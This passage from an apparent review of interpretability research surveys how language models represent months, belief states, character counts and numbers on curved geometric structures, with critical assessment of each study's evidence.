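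They trained a network to compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia, and then to rebuild the lists. (Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this network has fewer internal dimensions than inputs.) If fⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, the rebuilt value for word i is

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ), summed over all j ≠ i

Interference is the sum of other words' contributions to a word's rebuilt value. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, the presence of "December" raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas", which is usually correct. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel. When interference wrongly raises a value, a negative bias bᵢ and the ReLU can remove it. The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and PCA on the original word lists, without a network, also gave a circle.

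Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours this arrangement because its squared weights have a smaller sum. Projecting the lists onto their 1,000 main directions of variation requires a sum of only 1,000, whereas filtering out interference requires about 10,000, because each word's vector must have a length of about one.

In a smaller experiment with 12 cyclically correlated features, Prieto and colleagues found that the arrangement depended on the number of dimensions available. With fewer than six, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to separate the two features in each pair. With 12, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

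Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that the circle remains even with ample space, because the dot products must still match the co-occurrence table. The results differ because the training goals differ. A network that only has to copy its input does best when features don't overlap at all, whereas a word embedding has to reproduce the associations between words. A language model has to predict words from their context, which is closer to the second goal, so its circles should be less sensitive to width than those of Prieto and colleagues. Training the same language model at several widths would test this.

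### What a circle in a plot establishes

The explanation has two steps. First, text statistics make the similarity of two representations depend on the distance between their values. Second, such similarities make the principal components sinusoidal. The second step is algebra and holds for any data with such similarities. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024), Park derives the same kind of result for physical systems on a regular grid. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording discuss work by Shinn showing that PCA finds oscillations in smooth or shifted signals even when the data doesn't oscillate. They warn that very different datasets can have similar components. The first step needs evidence in each case. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026), which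 uses the argument for numbers, states that it doesn't prove that its data or task creates the symmetry.

A plot of two components can also make a weak pattern look perfect, so the share of variance they contain is more informative than the neatness of the circle. If the similarities in the example were 1 for the same month, 0.1 for neighbours and zero for all others, the months would be almost orthogonal. A plot of the top two components would still show an exact circle, but they would contain only 22% of the variance instead of 48%. If the months were completely orthogonal, any two components would contain 18%.

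The circle of months also doesn't show that the model computes with it. Circles can arise because a computation uses them. Prieto and colleagues found them in a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), although no two numbers in its data were correlated. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 94% when they removed everything except the sine and cosine coordinates, but fell to 3% when they removed those coordinates instead. They suggest checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data, since a shape without matching correlations probably serves a computation. This check can't show whether a language model computes with the circle of months, because the text has cyclic correlations that would produce a circle either way.

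The interventions by Engels and colleagues are more informative, since they indicate that the model reads the day from the circle's plane, but they don't show that it adds days by rotating the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle at the word "August", but it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts the sum to February. Feucht and colleagues could not find a circle for the answer at the layer and token where the model forms the sum.

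## Beliefs about hidden states, and separate subspaces for separate factors

Texts sometimes name the month, as with the word "August", but more often they contain only clues that a good predictor has to weigh. A sentence about packing skis makes January more likely than July without ruling either out. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers represent this kind of uncertainty geometrically in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used artificial sequences for which they could calculate the correct probabilities exactly.

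### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model produces tokens from states that a reader never sees. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Take a process with two states, A and B:

- From A, it always emits a 1, and is equally likely to stay in A or move to B.
- From B, it is equally likely to emit a 0 and return to A, or to emit a 1 and stay in B.

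Each token has a transition matrix T. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting that token while moving from state i to state j. The matrix for 1 has the rows (½, ½) and (0, ½), and the matrix for 0 has the rows (0, 0) and (½, 0).

A belief state b lists the probabilities that an ideal reader, who knows the process, assigns to the hidden states. After each token, the reader multiplies b by that token's matrix and divides by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

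b′ = bT / (sum of the entries of bT)

Suppose the belief is (½, ½) and the next token is a 1. The product bT is (¼, ½). Its entries sum to ¾, the probability the reader had given to a 1, and dividing by that sum gives the new belief, (⅓, ⅔). A second 1 gives (¼, ¾) and a third gives (⅕, ⅘). A 0 resets the belief to (1, 0), because the process emits a 0 only when it returns to A. The two hidden states here lead to infinitely many beliefs, so predicting a process can require keeping track of more states than generating it.

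Beliefs over two states lie on a line segment, and beliefs over three states fill a triangle. In general, beliefs over n states fill a simplex, a shape with n − 1 dimensions. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for every state.

### A fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment by Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. The state stays the same 90% of the time. The token matches the new state 85% of the time and is otherwise one of the other two. Each token's update maps the triangle of beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Repeating these maps over a long sequence produces a fractal of copies within copies.

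They trained a transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations to predict the next token. They then calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to predict those beliefs from the final activations. The predicted beliefs formed the fractal, including much of its fine detail.

The fractal appeared gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also produced the fractal when applied to the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, which shows that it cannot produce a fractal from unrelated data.

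Every belief in Mess3 implies different probabilities for the next token, so the network might represent only its next prediction. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It avoids this problem because many of its 36 possible beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but all the layers joined together did. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions.

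This comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the recovered points came from a regression fitted to beliefs, and joining the layers gave that regression hundreds of dimensions in which to place 36 points. Still, the fit improved as the network's predictions improved. The task also doesn't require a linear representation of beliefs, since Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves it without one.

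### Whether the network uses the recovered plane

Shai and colleagues did not change any activations, so their results left open whether the network uses the plane they had found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, took the same trained Mess3 network and tried to move it from one belief to another. They compared the plane from ordinary regression with the plane from ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with a plane that they had trained directly to change the output in the right way. Both error columns give mean squared errors:

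| Plane | Error in reading beliefs | Error in output after intervention | Variance of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs best, but moving activations in its plane hardly affected the output. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. For a principal component with variance σ² and covariance c with the belief, the weight is

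w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a component along which the activations barely vary can get an enormous weight for a tiny covariance. The plane from ordinary regression was almost at right angles to the one trained on interventions (89.8°), while the ridge plane was 29° away from it.

The network uses a plane that carries its beliefs, but the sharpest picture of the fractal may come from directions that don't affect its output. Emneby and colleagues don't explain why those directions carry any information about beliefs. One possible explanation is that a linear map has to turn the final activations into log-probabilities, which are a curved function of the belief. The plane the network uses would then hold a bent triangle, and the faint directions could supply the correction that straightens it.

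Neither experiment shows that the network applies the update rule token by token. It could instead compute each belief directly from recent tokens. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found something close to this in a one-layer transformer trained on a three-state process. Attention gathered the last few tokens, and the output closely matched that of the best linear predictor with a window of eight tokens. They also prompted 12 pretrained language models with such sequences. The models' predictions approached the optimum as the sequences grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched their behaviour in every setting.

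### Joint and factored beliefs

Most texts depend on several hidden things at once, such as the topic, the speaker's mood and the grammar of an unfinished sentence. Suppose two copies of the A/B process run side by side, and each pair of outputs appears as one of four tokens. If the belief about the first copy is (⅓, ⅔) and the belief about the second is (¼, ¾), multiplying them gives the joint belief over AA, AB, BA and BB, which is (1/12, 3/12, 2/12, 6/12). A joint representation stores three independent numbers, since the four must add up to one, while a factored representation stores two, one for each copy.

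For factors with d₁, d₂, …, d_N states, the two forms need

joint: d₁d₂…d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

dimensions. The joint form grows exponentially with the number of factors. Eight factors with three states each would need 6,560 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, while the factored form would need 16.

Factoring loses nothing if the factors are conditionally independent, which means that the transition matrix of each token is itself a product of one matrix per factor. Writing ⊗ for multiplying every entry of one list or matrix by every entry of the other,

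(b₁ ⊗ b₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = b₁T₁ ⊗ b₂T₂

so a product of beliefs remains a product after the update. Other processes break this rule. If the copies are certain to be in the same state, but each state is equally likely, the joint belief is (½, 0, 0, ½). Each factor on its own has the belief (½, ½), exactly as if the copies were unrelated, and the fact that they match is lost.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) proposed the factored world hypothesis, which holds that transformers tend to learn factored representations, with each factor in its own orthogonal subspace, even when this makes their predictions worse.

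### Five factors in eleven dimensions

The test combined five factors: three Mess3 processes and two "Bloch Walks", which are based on a quantum bit and whose possible states form a disc instead of a triangle. Each factor has a three-dimensional state space. Each combination of the five outputs, or sub-tokens, became one of 432 tokens, and the sub-tokens could not be inferred from the token's number. The joint form needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the factored form needs 5 × 2 = 10.

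The intrinsic dimension is 10 in both forms, but in the joint form the products curve through all 242 dimensions, so PCA can distinguish the two.

After training, 11 principal components held 95% of the variance of the activations. The factored form would need 10 and the joint form 135 (fewer than its full 242 dimensions, because its variance is uneven). In the main experiment, the activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, so the more important result is that a network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint form, also settled close to the factored form.

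To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied the outputs of one factor while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average, and applied PCA. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the full dataset had 12 dimensions. They interpret this near-match as approximate orthogonality, but it shows only that the subspaces are nearly linearly independent. Two lines at an angle of 10° are far from orthogonal, yet their dimensions also add up because together they span a plane.

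Their second test measures angles directly. For two subspaces whose smaller dimension is d, the overlap is

(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_d) / d

where the θs are the angles between the subspaces, found by pairing up their closest directions. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The overlaps between the leading planes of the factors were substantial before training and fell markedly for all ten pairs. In 120 dimensions, low overlap is not remarkable in itself, because two random planes would average 2/120, or about 0.02. But the trained activations occupy only about 12 dimensions, where random planes would average 0.17.

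The structure is already present in the embedding table, before the first layer. The table had about 12 directions of appreciable size, which sorted the 432 tokens by their sub-tokens. The results also held when the factors formed a chain, where earlier factors influenced how later ones behaved, making them correlated but still conditionally independent. In that case, 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance.

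### Noisy tokens and other architectures

Shai and colleagues made the factored form lose information by replacing each token, with probability ε, with a random one. A reader who sees an unexpected token can't tell whether all five factors did something unusual or the token is noise. Either every part of the token is informative or none is, so the beliefs about the factors become correlated, and the factored form can't represent that correlation.

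Within a few hundred training steps, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions at every noise level from 0.1% to 50%. They stayed close to the factored form with up to 5% noise, but with 10% or more they later spread into more dimensions as the network's predictions kept improving.

Shai and colleagues see the early phase as evidence of a built-in preference for factoring. But networks often learn the most useful patterns first. Here the separate beliefs probably account for most of what can be predicted, and the correlations between factors only refine the predictions, so any gradual learner might pick up the correlations later. One could distinguish these explanations by training a network on a process in which the correlations matter more than the separate beliefs.

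Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state forward, gave mixed results. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions also had 95% of its variance in 10 dimensions. One with 64 dimensions used about 16, and an LSTM spread its activations more widely even with 32 dimensions. All were closer to the factored form than to the joint one, and linear maps could recover all five factors. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the differences come from the architectures or from how they train.

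### Beliefs or predictions

Shai and colleagues note that, in these experiments, each factor's belief corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next sub-token. The test can distinguish joint from factored geometry, but it can't show whether the activations represent hidden states or only the next prediction.

The output layer gives a separate reason to expect factoring. If the factors are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five sub-tokens, so

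log P(token) = log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅

The final matrix computes these log-probabilities linearly from the last activation, up to a shared constant. A factored activation provides the required sum of five parts. This sum needs at most 12 dimensions: two for each factor with three sub-tokens and three for each factor with four. Shai and colleagues measured the activations just before the output, where the need to produce this sum is strongest, and found 11 or 12 dimensions. The noisy runs don't rule out this explanation of the factoring, because noise also prevents the log-probability from splitting into a sum. The explanation accounts less easily for the starting vectors, which are also factored. A stronger test would use factors like the process with 36 beliefs, where different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction.

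In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a similar network on five factors and reports that several share directions, based on plots in which a few principal components separated the sub-tokens of more than one factor. This is weak evidence against orthogonality, because PCA can return directions that mix two orthogonal subspaces when they have similar variance.

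All these networks are tiny by modern standards, and their training data had a simple, known structure. In 2024, Shai and colleagues pointed out that the belief simplex for natural language would have more dimensions than any residual stream, so a language model would have to compress it. Factoring is one way to compress it, but it is not known whether language divides into conditionally independent parts.

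### Hidden variables in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B generate 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated autoencoder directions at a time. The active direction was the hidden state. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and at 5% of tokens the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

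Ridge regression recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden state from this transformer's activations with an R² of 0.49. For a second transformer, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognising the current state from recent words, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring. This advantage disappeared at the start of documents, before the first change of state, where knowing the ring can't help.

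Jerpelea also distinguishes belief geometry, the arrangement of probability distributions with one point for each context, from concept geometry, the arrangement of the eight values themselves. The centroids of the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but this was partly an artefact. Just after a change, activations still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls neighbouring centroids together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the top two principal components.

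A weaker ring remained. The best-fitting circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variance between centroids, more than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders must be 2/7, or 29%, because eight centred points span seven dimensions and a circle uses two. The order is clearly not an accident, but the ring is a small part of how the states are arranged. Jerpelea did not test whether the transformer's predictions depend on the ring.

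Levinson looked for belief simplices in an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, without planting any, by grouping autoencoder atoms and keeping 13 groups whose combined activations resembled a triangle or tetrahedron. If position within such a shape represents a mixture of states, its coordinates together should predict the next token better than any single atom does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, and none of three random control groups did. Three controls are too few to rule out chance, because if the five passes had fallen at random among all 16 groups, the controls would have had none of them 29% of the time. In one group, the corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, and steering between first and third person partly worked. Levinson presents the results as preliminary and does not claim to have shown that Gemma tracks beliefs.

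Researchers at Goodfire instead define beliefs as the probability of each of six emotions given the story so far. As in Levinson's work, there is no known process from which to calculate the correct probabilities.

### Inferred means and spreads

Numbers offer a compromise, since a pretrained model can process them and the right answer is still known. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

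They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, then varied the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In a PCA plot of layer 14, each series formed a smooth curve, and the two curves looked roughly orthogonal. Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in OLMo and LFM models.

Sarfati and colleagues call these shapes beliefs, but the shapes differ from the simplices of Shai and colleagues. An ideal estimate of the mean from 400 numbers with a spread of 100 is uncertain by only about 5. The curve therefore shows how the model arranges near-certain beliefs about different means, but little about how it encodes uncertainty. Beliefs and predictions are also hard to separate here, because the mean and spread determine the probabilities for the next number.

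Llama's uncertainty is easier to see when the source of the numbers changes. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean to 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. An estimator that assumed the source never changes would average all the numbers, and after 100 new ones it would still predict a mean of about 336. Llama adapted much faster than that, and faster still when the source switched repeatedly, as if it had inferred from the list that changes were common.

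They then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 towards 700 by changing its last-layer activations. When they moved along the straight line between the two average activations, the predicted mean passed through 500, but the spread rose well above 100. When they followed a curve fitted through the averages for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100. The second method used more information, including the average for 500 itself. The results show that the midpoint of the straight line represents a mean of 500 poorly, as one would expect if the averages lie on a curve.

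Nothing in the task requires a curve. Under a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the log-probability of a number n is

nμ/σ² − n²/(2σ²)

plus a term that is the same for every n and so doesn't affect the prediction. Two directions would be enough, one with strength μ/σ² and one with strength 1/σ². At a fixed spread, all the means would then lie on a straight line, and the point halfway between 300 and 700 would give a mean of 500 with an unchanged spread (ignoring the final rescaling step). The widening indicates that Llama does not use this format. Its predictions only approximate a normal distribution, and small errors far from the mean may matter a great deal when two distributions are averaged in this way.

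Sarfati and colleagues tried to estimate the centroid for any mean and spread by adding a shift for the mean to a shift for the spread, but the estimates were inaccurate. Mean and spread are a poor test of whether a model represents independent factors in separate subspaces, because they interact in the prediction itself. Even in the ideal two-direction format, raising the mean from 500 to 700 changes μ/σ² by 0.02 when the spread is 100 and by only 0.005 when it is 200.

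An independent reproduction with the same model recovered the curves, the response to a switch, the steering results and the failure of the additive formula. Sarfati and colleagues had also trained a probe for each of several means and reported that they could accurately predict the probe for an intermediate mean from the others. This result did not replicate; the match was much weaker, even with the original code. They had also found that the dimension of the probes drops at the last layer, which the reproduction attributed at least partly to the algorithm used to train the probes.

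### Whole functions as features

The probes in that experiment come from a more general idea. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, argue that a feature can be a whole function instead of a single number. A belief about the date, for example, assigns a probability to every day of the year. They call such a feature a field. An ordinary linear probe has one direction, while a linear field probe has a direction Ψ(z) for every value z, and reads the function from an activation x as

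f(z) = x · Ψ(z)

Sarfati and colleagues found that, for the means, these directions changed smoothly with z. The probes told nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked only for means close to them.

Yocum and colleagues proved that the shape traced by Ψ(z) fully determines which functions a linear probe can read. For example, if Ψ(z) traces a flat circle as z runs through the months, x · Ψ(z) is always a single wave with one peak a year, so no activation x can give separate peaks at January and July when the text suggests it could be either month.

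The same limit appears if a model encodes an uncertain belief as the average of the points for each month, weighted by their probabilities. On a flat circle, an even split between January and July would land at the centre, and so would an even split between April and October. The second pair of waves, which bends the loop of months out of its plane, would separate these two beliefs, and a curve with more bends could distinguish more kinds of uncertainty.

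## How models compute with curved representations

The shape of a curve limits which functions a linear probe can read from it. The same limit applies to a model's layers, because they also read activations through linear maps. Researchers have traced a few small tasks through a network from input to output to find out what curvature contributes to a calculation. In the most detailed of these studies, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes when to start a new line of text.

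### Counting characters

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that predicts such text must predict the line breaks, but its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. The model has to learn how long tokens are, add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

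Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped varied prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line. Several experiments use a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose last line has 42 characters so far and ends in "also called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicts a line break. In a version about tin, the next word fits on the line and Haiku writes it.

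A linear probe predicted the character count from early activations with an R² of 0.985, but a linear probe can also succeed when the representation is curved. To see the shape, the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages formed a rippled curve resembling a helix.

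When they deleted this six-dimensional subspace from one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" passage by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. Making this swap only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. Haiku therefore uses the subspace, but the swap would work just as well if the averages lay on a straight line.

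### Dimensions and resolution

If every count had its own orthogonal direction, all counts would be equally easy to tell apart, but this one quantity would take up 150 dimensions. If the counts instead lay along a single ray from the origin, the activation for count 150 would need to be 150 times as long as the one for count 1. Transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them, which would remove most of that difference.

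A curve is a compromise. Suppose the counts are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, ignoring the fact that this puts 150 next to 1. Neighbouring counts are 2.4° apart, so the distance between them is 2 sin 1.2°, or 0.04. Now add two more circles, in separate planes, which the counts go around two and three times, and shrink all three so that the activation still has length one. The distance between neighbours becomes

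√( (4/3)(sin² 1.2° + sin² 2.4° + sin² 3.6°) ) = 0.09

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Distance between counts ten apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Three circles | 6 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Separate directions | 150 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With six dimensions, the counts are about twice as far apart as with two, at the same activation length. But the extra dimensions also cause ringing, which can make more distant counts look more alike than closer ones. In this example, counts 30 apart have a cosine similarity of −0.44, while counts 60 apart have −0.06.

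Haiku's count is still imprecise after the second layer, where probes trained to predict the exact count were typically off by five characters. The representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

### How attention heads build the count

The token embeddings already encode token length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens of the same length, the averages formed a rough circle with a ripple.

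Several attention heads in the first layer then estimate the count, mostly from how many tokens have passed since the last line break. At the start of a line, each of these heads puts all its attention on the previous line break, and after a certain number of tokens it shifts to the most recent ones. One head stays on the break for about four tokens, while writing a vector that represents a count of 5 to 20. After about eight tokens, its attention has left the break completely, and it writes a count of about 40, since each token is roughly five characters long. It then lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

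Other heads make the switch at different points in the line. Each head's output lies close to a ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The feed-forward networks affect the count only about a quarter as much as the heads, so the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

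### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku stores the width of a finished line at the line-break token, on a curve similar to the one for the count. To compute how much room is left, it has to compare that width, k, with the count i at the current token.

An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another. The dot product of the two results determines how much attention the earlier token receives. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the probe directions for every count and every width by one head's matrices. Before this step, the direction for each count was most similar to the direction for the same width, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, each count's direction was most similar to that of a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The head rotates one curve relative to the other,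 so it attends strongly to the line break when only a few characters are left on the line. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

On the idealised circle, a rotation by 12°, or five characters, gives the score

cos( 2.4°(k − i − 5) )

The score is highest when five characters are left, whatever the width. The peak is broad, though, and the score is still 0.81 with 20 characters left. With three circles, the head can rotate the planes by 12°, 24° and 36°. The score is then the average of three cosines and drops to 0.27 with 20 characters left, so the extra dimensions also make the comparison sharper.

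A linear map can slide a curve along itself like this if the curve is made of sine and cosine waves, but it can't do so for every bent curve. Haiku's curve is approximately made of such waves. They explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for their number.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional representation couldn't support this step, but their argument rules out only lines through the origin. If the count i and the width k lay on rays from the origin, the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps rising with i and does nothing distinctive near the end of the line of text. If every activation also had a constant coordinate, so that the count was (i, 1) and the width (k, 1), a head could compute i − k directly. That score would rise steadily towards the end of the line of text instead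 of peaking, but it would depend only on the room left. The better argument for the curve is that a straight line, even one that misses the origin, would have to fit 150 values into a limited range, making nearby values hard to tell apart.

One such head isn't enough, because the most closely examined one gave nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses several heads with different rotations, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a curve for the number of characters left, and two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance. Again, deleting this plane mainly damaged the prediction of line breaks. Changing the number of characters left in the "aluminum" passage changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

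### A flat boundary for the decision

Near the end of the network, Haiku combines the number of characters left, i, with the length of the next token, j. The token fits if

i − j ≥ 0

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for values of each quantity from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces and were only moderately curved. Adding the vectors for i and j therefore lets a flat boundary separate the pairs that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen token followed by a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen one without a line break 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word.

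The curvature has no obvious use at this step. The range is short, so nearby values are easy to separate, and the decision needs little more than one direction for each quantity. The researchers think the full mechanism is more complicated, since it must also handle words made of several tokens. They also do not settle how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### Inputs that mislead the count

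If the heads measure the count from the previous line break, a token that draws their attention away from that break should distort the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. They inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line. The heads then divided their attention between the line break and the "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the break.

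They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. The original probability of a line break was 0.79, and with most pairs a break remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones common in code, such as ">>" and "}}", reduced the probability sharply. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. Inserting "@@" could also make Haiku choose the wrong answer when asked which of two lines was shorter. These results are good evidence for the account of how the heads count, because the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism. They are weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, since any representation built by these heads would be vulnerable to the same disruption.

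Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* studied open models. It found that several recent families reliably predict line breaks in wrapped text, while even the largest GPT-2 does so poorly. Information about position in the line was usually clearest in the middle layers, whereas Haiku has a good estimate after two layers, so other models may compute this position differently.

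### Adding numbers on circles

To find the end of a line, a head only has to rotate a curve by a fixed angle, but to add two numbers, a model has to rotate it by an angle that depends on one of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the curve would be a helix, so they call it a generalised helix.

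To test the fit, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the one the helix predicts for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer. The table gives the increase as a fraction of the increase from copying in the right number's whole activation, using the layer where each method worked best.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
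|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the same number of principal components, even though principal components capture as much variance as possible. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no effect. Deleting the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. In the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components, so GPT-J probably uses other information about numbers for those tasks.

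Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

When GPT-J adds two numbers, its attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplications that the formula requires. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama, and they suspect this is because its feed-forward layers are designed differently.

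Feucht and colleagues, who had found that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers, also identified 28 neurons (single units of a feed-forward layer) in layer 18 that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two linear functions of the activation. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, each factor depends on a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons, which gives the kind of product in the formula. But in plain addition, both factors depend on both inputs in all 28 neurons, so this simple account doesn't fully apply.

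Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through the sum 6 + 8. The sum is 0 + 0 = 0 on the circle of period 2, 1 + 3 = 4 on the circle of period 5, and 6 + 8 = 14 on the circle of period 10, where 14 is the same point as 4. These results fit 4, 14, 24 and so on. A larger circle, such as one of period 100, distinguishes those candidates, which are 36° apart on it. It distinguishes 14 from 13 or 15 less reliably, because they are only 3.6° away, and the small circles supply that precision. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons of period 2, Llama's probabilities shifted from the right answer towards its neighbours.

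A straight line would have to be extremely accurate to do the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. Even with that fit, the typical error is about 1.6, and adding two numbers compounds it. Adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with a representation made of circles. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten, so the last digit was right. The researchers attribute these errors to the conversion into an answer, since they found no sign that carrying was the problem.

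Interventions on Llama support the same account. Switching off the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of their layer, reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the rest of the layer instead left it at 86%. Feucht and colleagues also copied activations in the relevant subspace from "6 + 8" into a question about months, and Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly into addition questions, it still gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes come from converting the sum back to a month.

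The evidence from steering the circles directly is weaker. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to make Llama give a chosen sum. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. At their natural size, the circles may be only part of what the later layers use.

### Comparing numbers along one direction

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) chose a task that might not require circular representations. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers, which it gets right for every pair. In layer 13, its representations of the numbers lie on a curve. The researchers trained a single direction so that swapping the activations' components along it between two prompts would change which number Qwen treated as larger.

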